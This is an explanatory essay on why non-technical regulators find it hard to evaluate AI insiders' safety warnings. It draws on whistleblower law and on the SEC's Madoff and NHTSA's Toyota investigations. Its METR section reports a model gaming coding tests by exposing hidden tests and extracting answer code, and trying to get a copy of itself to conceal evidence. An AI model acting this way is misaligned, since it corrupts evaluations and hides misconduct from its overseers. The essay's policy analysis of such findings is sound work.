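# Why technical AI safety concerns are hard for non-technical regulators to evaluate and act on

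## What an AI insider reports and what an agency must decide

A few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They test their models for abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Much of what they learn stays inside the company, along with records of what went wrong in internal use and staff arguments over whether the safeguards work.

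An insider is a current or former employee, a contractor or an outside tester who knows some of this non-public material. An insider who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower, and the information is a tip once it reaches a government agency. The official who opens the tip has rarely built or tested an AI system. Most agencies employ lawyers, accountants, examiners and administrators, and an agency staffed this way is a non-technical regulator. Its staff know how to read a contract, trace a payment and question a witness. It is much less clear whether they can tell a serious technical warning from a mistaken or spiteful one, or act on a serious warning once they recognize it.

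The problem is greater when officials cannot learn the same things elsewhere. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that this is often the case, because only the people who helped create a model will have the information and expertise to spot its risks.

### Three places to take a concern

An insider can raise a concern inside the company, with a regulator, or in public. Colleagues and managers will understand it without having the technical details explained, but they are also responsible for the release schedule and can end the insider's career. A journalist or an open letter can reach a wide audience, but neither obliges anyone to act. The main reason to go to a regulator is that it may be able to compel the company to answer. Insiders who are unsure can first seek outside advice, for instance from a service called Third Opinion.

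The law encourages people to use some of these routes and discourages them from using others. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had pressed departing employees to sign broad agreements to stay silent or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the agreements. A few weeks later current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law deals with illegal activity, and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet covered by any law.

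Bullock and Arnold found the same gap in mid-2025. California's general whistleblower statute, the most important protection for staff at these companies, covered only reports of law-breaking. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced that year, would also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The report would have to go to an appropriate government official or to someone inside the company. The bill would not cover conversations with journalists, and it probably would not cover fears of highly speculative future harm.

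### What would confirm the concern

Concerns also differ in what it would take to show they are true, and this matters more to an official than how alarming they sound.

Some insider reports allege that a company broke a rule. For example, a law might require a company to follow its own safety framework, the published document that sets out which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they require. An insider might have an email showing that managers skipped a promised test. The official can check this through routine legal work, which requires the framework, the email and someone to authenticate it.

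Other insiders report an incident, such as the theft of a model or an AI agent getting out of its test environment and into somebody else's computers. An agency needs technical help to reconstruct the event from logs. But whether it happened is a question of fact, and a victim outside the company may have some of the evidence.

A worrying test result is harder to evaluate, because it can be genuine and still mislead. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. The exercise made the news, but Guha and colleagues then found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. Their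 comparison is not evidence about today's far stronger models, but it shows that an official who confirms a transcript must still ask how much the model added to what anyone could find without it.

An insider may also make a forecast, for example that a model two generations away will escape human control. No document or log can confirm that today, so the official can only weigh the insider's reasoning and credibility. Guha and colleagues recall the alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, when a laboratory announced the first synthetic life form, Congress held a hearing and commentators predicted home-made plagues. No such plagues had arrived by the time Guha and colleagues wrote. A failed alarm like this explains why officials hesitate, though it is no evidence that the next alarm is false.

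A single tip can mix several of these. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own evaluation shows that a new model, with a little coaxing, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. They say it is highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. But a lawyer could most easily pursue the misleading statement, because that requires comparing it with the test results, not assessing how dangerous the model is.

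### The four questions

An agency holding such a tip has to determine whether it has authority over the matter, whether its staff can understand the report, whether they can check it independently of the company, and whether the agency could order a remedy. A "no" to any of these can stop the case, and each problem needs a different solution. Hiring engineers can help an agency understand the evidence but does not give it jurisdiction, which may require a new statute.

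Agencies may lack clear authority to act on an insider's warning about AI because few binding rules apply specifically to frontier models. Guha and colleagues list eight US federal agencies that already regulate some use of AI, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices, the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for hiring. A warning that a general-purpose model deceives its testers doesn't clearly fall under any of these agencies' mandates.

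Regulators struggle to understand AI safety concerns because the methods keep changing. When Guha and colleagues wrote, researchers had no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk. California's frontier AI law has since defined it as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but the definition does not specify how to measure whether a given model poses that risk. Developers can also improve a model's abilities after release through further training, better prompts or added software tools, so a correct finding may be out of date within months. Few people in government can keep up with these changes, and fewer than one per cent of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022.

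An insider's report is hard to check because the company holds the model, the logs and the unpublished results. US regulators have a similar problem with food labels. Guha and colleagues note that the FDA stopped randomly sampling foods decades ago, and Congress's auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. The problem is milder for food because anyone can buy a tin of soup and send it to a laboratory, while nobody outside the company can buy an unreleased model.

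Legal remedies such as fines, damages and prosecutions mostly follow harm, but an AI warning often concerns harm that has not happened yet. In the cyberattack example, Bullock and Arnold think an enterprising prosecutor might be able to bring successful charges after a disaster. To act before a disaster, an agency would have to order a preventive measure, such as a delayed release, a limit on who may use the model, or tighter security around the files that contain it. Each of these is expensive for the company, and the event it guards against may never happen. A court reviewing the order would want good evidence, so the agency would again face the problem of checking the warning.

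### One test, three numbers

An evaluation from the summer of 2026 shows how much can depend on a technical choice that a layman would not know anyone had made. METR (2026), a non-profit third-party evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to estimate its "50% time horizon".

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day. The testers recorded how consistently it finished each one, then calculated the task length at which it would succeed half the time. That length is given in hours of human work, and eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it does not measure how long the model runs.

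Testers detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model METR had run on the same test software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the tests its work would face. In another, it extracted concealed source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how the testers treated those attempts.

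Suppose a law required companies to get an agency's consent before releasing any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, which is about three working days for a person. These figures come from METR.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval | Does the estimate exceed 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
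| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | Yes |

The same model, on the same test runs, is exempt under one scoring convention and covered under the other two. A rule that said only "above 24 hours" would let whoever scored the runs choose the convention.

Even after the convention is fixed, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The standard method gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, but the data leave values from 5 to 40 hours reasonably open, and the threshold falls within that range. If the law makes the agency prove that the model is over the threshold, the agency loses, because the true figure could be as low as 5 hours. A company required to prove that the model is under the threshold would also lose, because the figure could be as high as 40. Even the 71-hour estimate would not be enough for an agency with the burden of proof, because the range around it starts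 at 13 hours, which is still below the threshold.

To choose, an official would first need to know what the threshold is for. If it is meant to represent skill at long software projects, counting a stolen answer as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's skill, since it might have been able to complete the task without cheating. If the legislature was worried about models that evade restrictions, the cheating itself is the relevant finding, and the time horizon is the wrong thing to regulate.

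The official would also need some understanding of the test. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs to 11,400 hours, so exclusion is a less neutral compromise than it sounds. The amount of cheating can vary with the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so another competent tester might get different numbers. And if the longest tasks take a person about a day, a 24-hour threshold is at or beyond the limit of what the test can measure.

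METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. An official who read only the headline number would have missed this better evidence. Checking it would have meant asking OpenAI for it.

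In the same evaluation, METR also gave a reason why a falling count of violations, which most inspectors would read as good news, could be a bad sign. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model in some fairly blatant misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR took the detection as a reassuring sign that OpenAI could notice worse misbehaviour, but added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them.

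### What a government recipient needs

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, lists four things a government office needs to handle such reports. The first is information security, so that a report on a dangerous capability does not leak and spread the capability. The second is the technical competence to understand and analyse reports and draw conclusions from them. The third is what the paper calls governance capacity, meaning the organisational resources and legal authority to respond. The fourth is independence, so that the office acts impartially.

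Competence and governance capacity largely overlap with the questions about comprehension, authority and remedy. Security is an addition that a non-technical regulator could easily overlook, because an agency used to handling confidential accounts may never have held a document that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. The list has no separate entry for checking, though Kolt and colleagues do want outsiders to be able to verify developers' claims.

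Kolt and colleagues propose that, for commercial reasons, only government should receive details of how a company trains and deploys its models. Information on risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to other developers that submit reports, and to independent specialists, who would advise officials in fields where government is weak. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field. They name candidate bodies for this proposed system but do not rate them, and they describe the combination of traits as a new "muscle" that governments will have to grow.

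An executive order from President Biden required developers of the largest models to give the US government certain safety test results. But in 2024, an employee or independent researcher who wanted to volunteer a warning had no clear place to send it. Federal hotlines for other kinds of reports generally did not have AI specialists answering them.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the federal reporting duty. California now requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, New York has passed its own law, and the European Union's AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. An insider in 2026 has more places to send a report, but a new channel does not ensure that the people who receive the report can evaluate it. The federal whistleblower bill would not ensure this either, since it deals with how employers treat the person who reports.

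### The case for hiring the expertise

One could argue that officials' own technical knowledge matters less than this suggests. Judges who are not surgeons or structural engineers regularly decide cases about botched operations and collapsed bridges, after hearing experts from both sides and seeing how well they answer questions. Agencies also hire consultants and convene advisory panels. On this view, a regulator that can demand the model, the logs and testimony under oath can hire experts to supply whatever understanding it lacks. Without those powers, even a regulator full of computer scientists can read only what the company chooses to publish.

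The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation lends this some support. METR had plenty of expertise but no right to publish freely. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, and OpenAI could lawfully have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review, but it also says nobody should treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

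Guha and colleagues have doubts about government capacity, but they note that the FDA built up relevant expertise by reviewing medical devices that use AI. It approved the first in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. They also recommend a system for reporting incidents, partly because it takes limited technical capacity to run, and outside audits, because these could verify companies' claims without drastically expanding the agencies.

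The weak point is the stage before hiring, when somebody has to notice that a tip deserves an expert, find one who does not depend on the company for work, and ask the right question. Guha and colleagues observe that agencies without AI expertise may not know what information to ask for, and that AI auditing is still new, with no settled body of certified and independent auditors. The FDA's experience does not carry over easily, because medical devices, unlike general-purpose models, have narrow purposes. In the time-horizon case, an official who hired three good experts might well have received the three numbers in the table.

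Hired experts therefore seem adequate for assessing reports of a broken rule and of most incidents, because they have a definite question to answer. They seem less reliable when specialists dispute what a test result means, and on a forecast they may only add more opinions. If authority and access matter more than staff knowledge, an agency with both should not miss a detailed and accurate warning.

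## The SEC and the warnings about Bernard Madoff

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors, could demand records from Bernard Madoff's firm and take him to court. It also received detailed warnings about him over 16 years. Madoff was a well-known Wall Street broker with a side business managing money for wealthy clients and investment funds. That business was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays investors their supposed profits out of other investors' deposits. He confessed in December 2008, before the SEC had discovered the fraud.

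The SEC's Inspector General, H. David Kotz, then investigated the agency. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009) reported no evidence that a financial or personal tie to Madoff had influenced anyone who worked on his case. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), Kotz counted six substantive complaints and two press articles that should have made the SEC ask whether Madoff was trading at all.

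The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, who managed derivatives at an investment firm called Rampart. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Markopolos had never worked for Madoff, but in late 1999 a colleague told him about Madoff's remarkably steady returns. Rampart wanted to compete for the same clients and asked him to copy the strategy. He soon concluded that the strategy could not have produced those returns.

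### The strategy Madoff claimed to follow

Madoff called his method a split-strike conversion. He said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large American companies, chosen to track the S&P 100, an index of 100 such companies. He said he also bought put options on the index and sold call options to raise income. A put option pays its owner if the index falls below an agreed level, so it works like insurance on the shares. A call option obliges its seller to pay out if the index rises above an agreed level. The seller keeps the buyer's fee but gives up most of the benefit of a strong month.

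Suppose, for example, that the index is at 100, the puts pay out below 98, the calls cost the seller money above 102, and the fees for the two cancel out.

| Change in the index over a month | Gain or loss on the shares | Gain or loss on the options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10 | −10 | +8 | −2 |
| Falls by 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rises by 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Rises by 10 | +10 | −8 | +2 |

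The options reduce both monthly losses and monthly gains. Dividends and a surplus of fees might turn a small monthly loss into a gain, but an investor who follows this strategy should still usually lose money when the market drops.

### Two arguments that the returns were false

Markopolos had a one-page marketing document with Madoff's monthly returns from 1993 to March 2000. He told Congress that he suspected fraud within five minutes and had proved it to his own satisfaction in less than four hours (Markopolos, *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, 2009).

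Markopolos's first argument was that the returns did not follow the market. He compared them with those of the S&P 500, the broader index that Madoff used for comparison, and found a correlation of 6%. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two moved in step, and 0% that they had no such relationship. Markopolos would have expected about 50% and accepted anything from 30% to 60%. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one series that the other can account for. At 50%, the market would account for a quarter of the variation in Madoff's returns, but at 6% it accounts for less than 0.5%.

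A reader can follow the same point by counting months, without knowing what correlation is. The S&P 500 fell in 28 of the 87 months on the sheet, and Madoff reported a loss in 3. Even if all 3 of his losses came in those 28 months, he avoided a loss in the other 25.

Madoff's worst reported month was a loss of 0.55%, which was also hard to believe. With 33 equal holdings, each would be about 3% of the portfolio, so one company's collapse would cost him about 3% in a month. An 18% fall in one share would produce his worst reported month if the other prices didn't change. Puts on the whole index would give little protection against trouble at one company.

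Markopolos had reason to doubt that Madoff simply had a gift for timing and sold before the market fell, an ability that one of the press articles had described in 2001. He had run a similar product himself and knew what skill could achieve. His product earned about two thirds of the market's return with a third of the risk, and it sometimes lagged well behind the market. Madoff claimed 82% of the return with less than 22% of the risk and almost no bad months.

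The second argument was that Madoff's stated strategy required more S&P 100 options than existed. To protect a portfolio, an investor needs enough put options to cover its value, and a standard index option covers 100 times the index. If the index stands at 600, one contract covers $60,000 of shares. A hedge fund manager's 2003 complaint to the SEC concerned $8 billion to $10 billion of supposed trading. Covering $9 billion at that index level would take 150,000 puts, and the strategy also called for selling calls. The *Wall Street Journal* printed the number of contracts outstanding on the Chicago options exchange, and Markopolos used those figures to find the shortfall in less than half an hour.

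Madoff could answer that he traded privately with banks rather than on the exchange. Employees of another investment firm considered this explanation in internal emails that the SEC came across in April 2004. They reasoned that the exchange's volume was too small for his trades and that he could not plausibly have found anyone to take the other side of so many private ones.

Neither argument established which crime Madoff was committing. In 2000 Markopolos thought that Madoff was either inventing the returns or earning real ones by front-running, which means trading ahead of a customer's large order. Front-running is also illegal, so either possibility would have justified an investigation, but front-running was a more familiar thing for the SEC to look for.

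### What happened to each submission

Markopolos took his first report, eight pages long, to the SEC's Boston office in May 2000. Ed Manion, an SEC employee who had been a trader and portfolio manager, understood it and arranged a meeting with Grant Ward, the head of enforcement there. According to Markopolos, Ward could not follow any of the concepts. Markopolos is not a neutral witness, but the SEC Office of Inspector General concluded that Ward had decided not to pursue the report and called Ward's later testimony about it suspect.

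A second, longer version followed in 2001. Kotz dates it to March and Markopolos to October. The Boston office forwarded it to the New York office, which Markopolos says never contacted him about it.

The third version, in the autumn of 2005, was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". According to Institutional Investor's *The Number 29*, it was 19 single-spaced pages long and gave 29 reasons to doubt the profits. Markopolos now thought a Ponzi scheme was much more likely than front-running, because Madoff's funds had grown so large that his brokerage customers would have noticed front-running.

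This time New York opened an investigation, but its staff doubted the memorandum from the start. In the email exchange *Madoff Investment Securities* (Sollazzo and Bachenheimer, 2005), the two discussed whom to consult, and Sollazzo replied that these were basically some of the same issues his office had already investigated. Peter Lamore, an examiner who had looked at Madoff's firm, had been "a bit spooked" by talk of a Ponzi scheme close to collapse, but felt much better after reading the analysis. In the emails titled *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (Lamore, Nee and Markopolos, 2005), he told colleagues that the author wanted to make money and lacked the examiners' detailed understanding of the firm.

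The remark about money had some basis. The SEC could then pay rewards only in insider-trading cases, and Markopolos had added wording to preserve a claim in case the crime turned out to be front-running. But he argued mainly that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, and he acknowledged in the memorandum, in a passage that Skinner (2008) reproduced, that he would earn nothing if that was the crime.

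Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* also reports the finding that a branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and would not pick up the thick file he offered. According to Kotz, the investigation focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that invested with him had disclosed enough to their own clients. The SEC made him register in 2006, but he continued the fraud.

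Markopolos tried again, telling another SEC official by email that the New York branch chief seemed to lack the mathematics to understand the violations. The email, headed *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, also contained much simpler evidence, which he had heard second-hand. An investor had asked Madoff for records of individual options trades, compared them with the public feed of options prices and sales, found no matches and withdrawn his money. Markopolos later forwarded the email to Kotz, in 2009.

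### The checks nobody finished

Other complaints had already led the SEC to examine Madoff. A Washington team did most of its work in 2004 and a New York team in 2005, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), prepared by outside experts, covers both examinations.

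The experts found that the examination teams were short of relevant skills. The New York office waited eight months to begin, partly so that it could use an examiner thought to understand options, and never asked whether another SEC office could lend one. The Washington team looked for front-running because that was its area of expertise, although the complaint that prompted the examination never mentioned it. Neither team included the SEC's specialists in investment advisers, who would have known to verify the returns and find out who held the clients' shares.

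The most important step, in the experts' view, was to confirm Madoff's trades with someone other than Madoff. SEC staff came close several times.

| When | Record keeper | What the SEC's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Depository Trust Company, which records the securities that brokers hold | Obtained its records, but from Madoff |
| December 2003 | NASD, the brokers' regulatory body | Drafted a request for his trades and did not send it |
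| May 2005 | Barclays, which Madoff said handled trades in London | Asked for his trades, heard that his account had no recent activity, and did not contact the affiliate that Barclays named |
| 2006 investigation | NASD | Asked about his options on one date, heard that there were none, and stopped |
| 2006 investigation | European trading partners | Drafted a letter and did not send it |

In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, but they did not call the company. The ABA Journal reports that he later told the Inspector General's office he had expected the investigators to call on Monday morning and had thought it was all over.

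The outside experts made the comparison themselves in 2009. Madoff's paperwork for one client fund showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005, almost 400 times the 90,200 shares in those companies that the depository's records showed for his whole firm. Most of those 90,200 shares probably belonged to his ordinary brokerage business. Statements for another client also showed 12 times as many Oracle shares traded on one day in March 2005 as Madoff's firm had reported to the Nasdaq market.

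American records would not have settled the matter immediately, because they would not show the trades Madoff told examiners he made in Europe before the American markets opened. The experts thought such volumes implausible at those hours, but an examiner would have needed European records to be sure. The experts could not verify his options trading at all, because the data were incomplete. Even so, they concluded that some follow-up on the mismatch in shares would probably have exposed the fraud.

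### Mathematics, or a letter to the depository

People often cite the case as proof that lawyers cannot regulate what they lack the math to understand. Markopolos has encouraged this view, and his account of the 2000 meeting supports it. If Ward had understood the correlation argument, he might have opened an investigation five years earlier.

A lack of expertise explains much less of what happened later. By 2004 the SEC had opened an examination, and its staff did not need to understand options to compare two share counts. Markopolos needed mathematics because he had no right to see the records. The SEC could obtain the data that exposed the trades, as could the brokers' regulatory body, Nasdaq and the clearing company, but Madoff's investors and their auditors could not. Kotz found that several private firms had decided against investing with Madoff because of the same warning signs, even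 though they had no power to compel information.

The SEC missed some checks for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. When New York examiners wanted to visit the funds that invested with Madoff, their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money. The Washington team never sent its letter because going through the data would take too long. Its managers later moved the team to a review of mutual funds, and it never returned to the Madoff examination.

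Still, expertise mattered. An official has to know that the depository exists, that its records should match a client's statement, and that "no activity" is an alarming answer from a bank that supposedly handles billions of dollars in trades. Kotz found that the enforcement staff were confused about fundamental aspects of Madoff's operations and accepted his evasive or contradictory answers as plausible. One New York examiner did write down the right question, asking who was on the other side of the private options contracts. Madoff said he had stopped using options, and the examiner let the matter drop, although the examination team had press articles and emails that contradicted him.

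The SEC's handling of Madoff suffered more from a lack of practical knowledge about the records trades leave than from a lack of mathematics, and the agency did not use the employees who had that knowledge. It also did not routinely check answers against a third party's records. Kotz was judging in hindsight, and the SEC was receiving hundreds of thousands of tips and complaints a year. These facts might excuse the failure to open a case in 2000, but they are a weaker excuse for the teams that already had Madoff's files.

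The failed examinations also helped Madoff reassure hesitant investors. He told them that the SEC had looked at his business, and some took comfort that it had found no fraud.

### What the SEC changed afterwards

Kotz made 58 recommendations, according to International Business Times' *Madoff scandal prompts dozens of SEC reforms*. The examinations office accepted all 37 that dealt with examinations. Kotz recommended that examiners who receive a specific allegation of fraud verify a sample of trades or balances with an independent party, that the office's director hear about any tip staff have not assessed within 30 days, and that half of the examination staff earn a relevant professional qualification within three years. For the enforcement division, he proposed that someone experienced in the subject read a tip before anyone decides to drop it.

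The agency also set up an Office of Market Intelligence to sort tips, and by March 2010 it had put them into a single searchable database, according to the SEC. In January 2010 it named the leaders of five specialised enforcement units, including one for asset management, Hedgeweek reported. More than 300 examiners began training as fraud examiners. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)*, the SEC also recruited more industry veterans and made checks on clients' assets a routine part of examinations. A whistleblower reward programme followed.

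One reform that did not depend on the SEC's staff generally requires investment advisers who hold their clients' assets to pay for a surprise inspection every year. American Banker's *SEC Custody Rules Anti-Madoff* put the cost at $10,000 or more.

It is hard to tell how well these reforms work. The SEC (2012) pointed to a record number of enforcement actions, but that figure leaves out the frauds it missed. The reforms do show where the agency thought it had gone wrong. Many of them concern who reads a tip, who follows it up and whom they call, and few would require lawyers to do statistical analysis.

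### How far the comparison with AI holds

An agency with a tip about an AI model could easily repeat several of these mistakes. It might investigate the part its staff already understand, as the SEC did with front-running and registration. For example, it might win a case over a company's misleading public statement but leave the danger unexamined. The staff might accept a company's fluent explanation because they do not know what to ask next. And a company could cite an inconclusive government review as evidence that its model is safe.

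Manion's experience also suggests that hiring a few engineers may not be enough. He worked in the SEC's Boston office, understood the warning and kept pressing it for years, but he did not have the authority to open a case.

The comparison with AI is weaker on the law. Madoff's conduct was plainly illegal, so once the SEC established the facts, it could charge him in court. An official who confirms every detail of a tip about AI may still have no violation to charge and no court to go to.

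The comparison between Madoff and AI is weakest on how easily outsiders could check the claims. If Madoff had made his trades, there would have been records at a depository, a clearing company and the firms he traded with, all independent of him. Most of what happens inside an AI company leaves no equivalent outside record. A cloud provider that rented out the computers for an internal test could at most confirm that they were running. Markopolos could also build his case from a marketing sheet and a newspaper, which any official could have looked up, whereas an AI insider's evidence is usually confidential and copying it may breach a contract.

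Even with the records in hand, an AI official would have a harder question to answer than the SEC did. Whether the depository held 35 million shares was a yes-or-no question. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol all came from the same test runs, and an official with access to every log would still not have known from them which estimate to use.

The surprise inspections suggest one way to narrow the gap, because the SEC required independent checks in advance instead of relying on its own suspicion. A similar rule for AI might require companies to store their test logs with an outside body or admit inspectors without notice. Inspectors could confirm that a promised test took place and that the published result matches the log, but they would still need technical expertise to judge whether it was the right test.

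## The US road safety agency, Toyota's software and Tesla's driver assistance

An agency whose staff cannot judge a technical claim can ask another agency's engineers to do it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did this in 2010, when drivers suspected that faulty electronics were making Toyotas speed up on their own.

NHTSA has more power over carmakers than any US agency has over AI developers. It can order a recall for any defect that endangers the public, even if the car meets every specific standard. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report it within five business days. But NHTSA does not approve designs before cars go on sale, so it mostly finds defects after drivers have complained or crashed.

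### The complaints about Toyota

In older cars a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the cable with sensors, wires and a computer. Drivers of many makes had reported unintended acceleration for decades, but complaints about Toyotas rose sharply amid the publicity of 2009 and 2010.

NHTSA identified two mechanical defects, floor mats that could trap the pedal and some pedals that stuck. Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles for these defects and paid $48.8 million in penalties after NHTSA investigated whether the company had made several recalls on time, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019).

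After finding these causes, NHTSA decided not to investigate the electronics more deeply. Members of Congress then asked whether software could be to blame. *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (Transportation Research Board, 2012), a report by a National Academies committee, called it "troubling" that NHTSA could not answer such questions convincingly without NASA. The agency had defect investigators, a vehicle test centre in Ohio and long experience with this kind of complaint, but it needed NASA's specialists in software analysis, electronics, system safety and electromagnetic interference.

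NHTSA's legal task helps explain the gap. To establish a safety defect, it must prove that a substantial number of failures have happened or are likely to, and that they pose an unreasonable risk. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, a chapter of the same study, explains that NHTSA does not see its job as searching a design for plausible weaknesses and then looking for accidents they might have caused. NHTSA's investigators start with accidents, so for decades they had little need to read software.

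### What NASA's engineers examined

NASA's team had unrestricted access to Toyota's designs and the throttle system's source code. It concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, whose software had more than 280,000 lines of code. The engineers searched the code with automated tools, built models of the throttle controls and tested them on simulators. They also tested six cars that NHTSA had acquired from owners who had complained, exposing the cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels.

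NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide without storing an error code. One required two electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together looked like a driver pressing the pedal. The team found that one of these faults had already occurred in a pedal from one complaint, where a hair-like tin crystal had caused a short circuit between the sensors.

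The team used repair records to judge whether the double fault was likely. Suppose each fault independently affects one car in 1,000. About one car in a million would then have both faults, and about 2,000 times as many would have only one. A single fault usually triggers an error code and leads to a repair. If double faults were causing the reported accidents, the warranty records should have shown many more pedal repairs than they did.

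The other possibility was a software failure that opened the throttle and that the computer's safety monitor did not detect. Warranty records could not rule this out in the same way, because a software failure may leave no trace. The engineers could only search the code for a path to such a failure, and they found none. Toyota's proprietary coding standard made the search harder, since the usual automated tools are designed for industry-standard code. The program's tasks also shared one large block of memory, so analysts had to inspect some of it by hand.

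Test-driving the cars would not have settled the question either. NASA estimated that unintended acceleration was reported about once every 1.4 billion miles. At that rate, even if software had caused every case, six cars driven day and night at 60 miles per hour would be expected to produce one case about every 440 years.

NHTSA studied 58 crashes in which someone had reported or suspected unintended acceleration in a Camry. After it set aside cases with unusable data or no sign of unintended acceleration, 40 remained. Investigators attributed one to a floor mat and 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. In 29 of those 39, the car's crash recorder showed no braking. NHTSA had picked crashes where it expected to find recorder data, so the sample was not random, but it was strong evidence that driver error was common.

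NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the serious incidents. It added that the lack of proof that they were the cause "does not mean it could not occur". Ray LaHood, the Transportation Secretary and a former congressman, dropped that qualification when he announced the results in February 2011. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," he said, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. NHTSA had obtained the expertise it lacked, but LaHood still overstated the experts' findings.

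### The software expert in Oklahoma

Two years later, an Oklahoma jury heard different evidence about the same model of car. Jean Bookout's lawyer told the court that she was leaving a highway in September 2007 when her 2005 Camry sped out of control (Claims Journal, 2013). The crash injured Bookout, who was 76, and killed her 70-year-old passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

The main software witness against Toyota was Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in the small computers inside cars, medical devices and other machines. Like NASA, he read Toyota's source code. He recounts in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that he led a team of seven engineers from January 2012 in a secure room in Maryland. His report of April 2013 was more than 800 pages.

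Access was tightly restricted. A court order protected Toyota's code, and only two lawyers at the plaintiffs' firm could see the database, according to a news report that the Cole Legal Group (2013) reposted. Toyota opposed giving more of the firm's lawyers access, and Barr's report went to the court under seal.

Barr and another expert for the plaintiffs examined the code and Toyota's engineering process. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that has been critical of NHTSA, both concluded that the system was defective and dangerous, and that bugs and gaps in its fail-safes led to the crash. Barr testified that corrupted memory could stop one of the program's tasks, leaving the throttle open without reliably triggering a fail-safe.

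Barr also testified that the main processor in the 2005 Camry lacked error-correcting memory, which NASA had counted among the system's protections. If he was right, NASA's engineers were wrong about the hardware even though they had all the code they wanted.

The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled within hours, before the jurors could decide on punitive damages.

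### Why two expert examinations could differ

NASA was looking for an electronic fault that could realistically occur in ordinary driving and explain the complaints, while Barr had to help a jury decide what had caused one crash.

NHTSA and the Oklahoma jury could both be right. Suppose wrong-pedal errors caused 98 of 100 crashes and software caused the other two. An investigator would be right to attribute nearly all the crashes to drivers, and a jury hearing one of the two software cases would be right to find against the manufacturer. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from NHTSA's crash recorder data that Bookout pressed the wrong pedal, or from the Oklahoma verdict that software caused the complaints in general.

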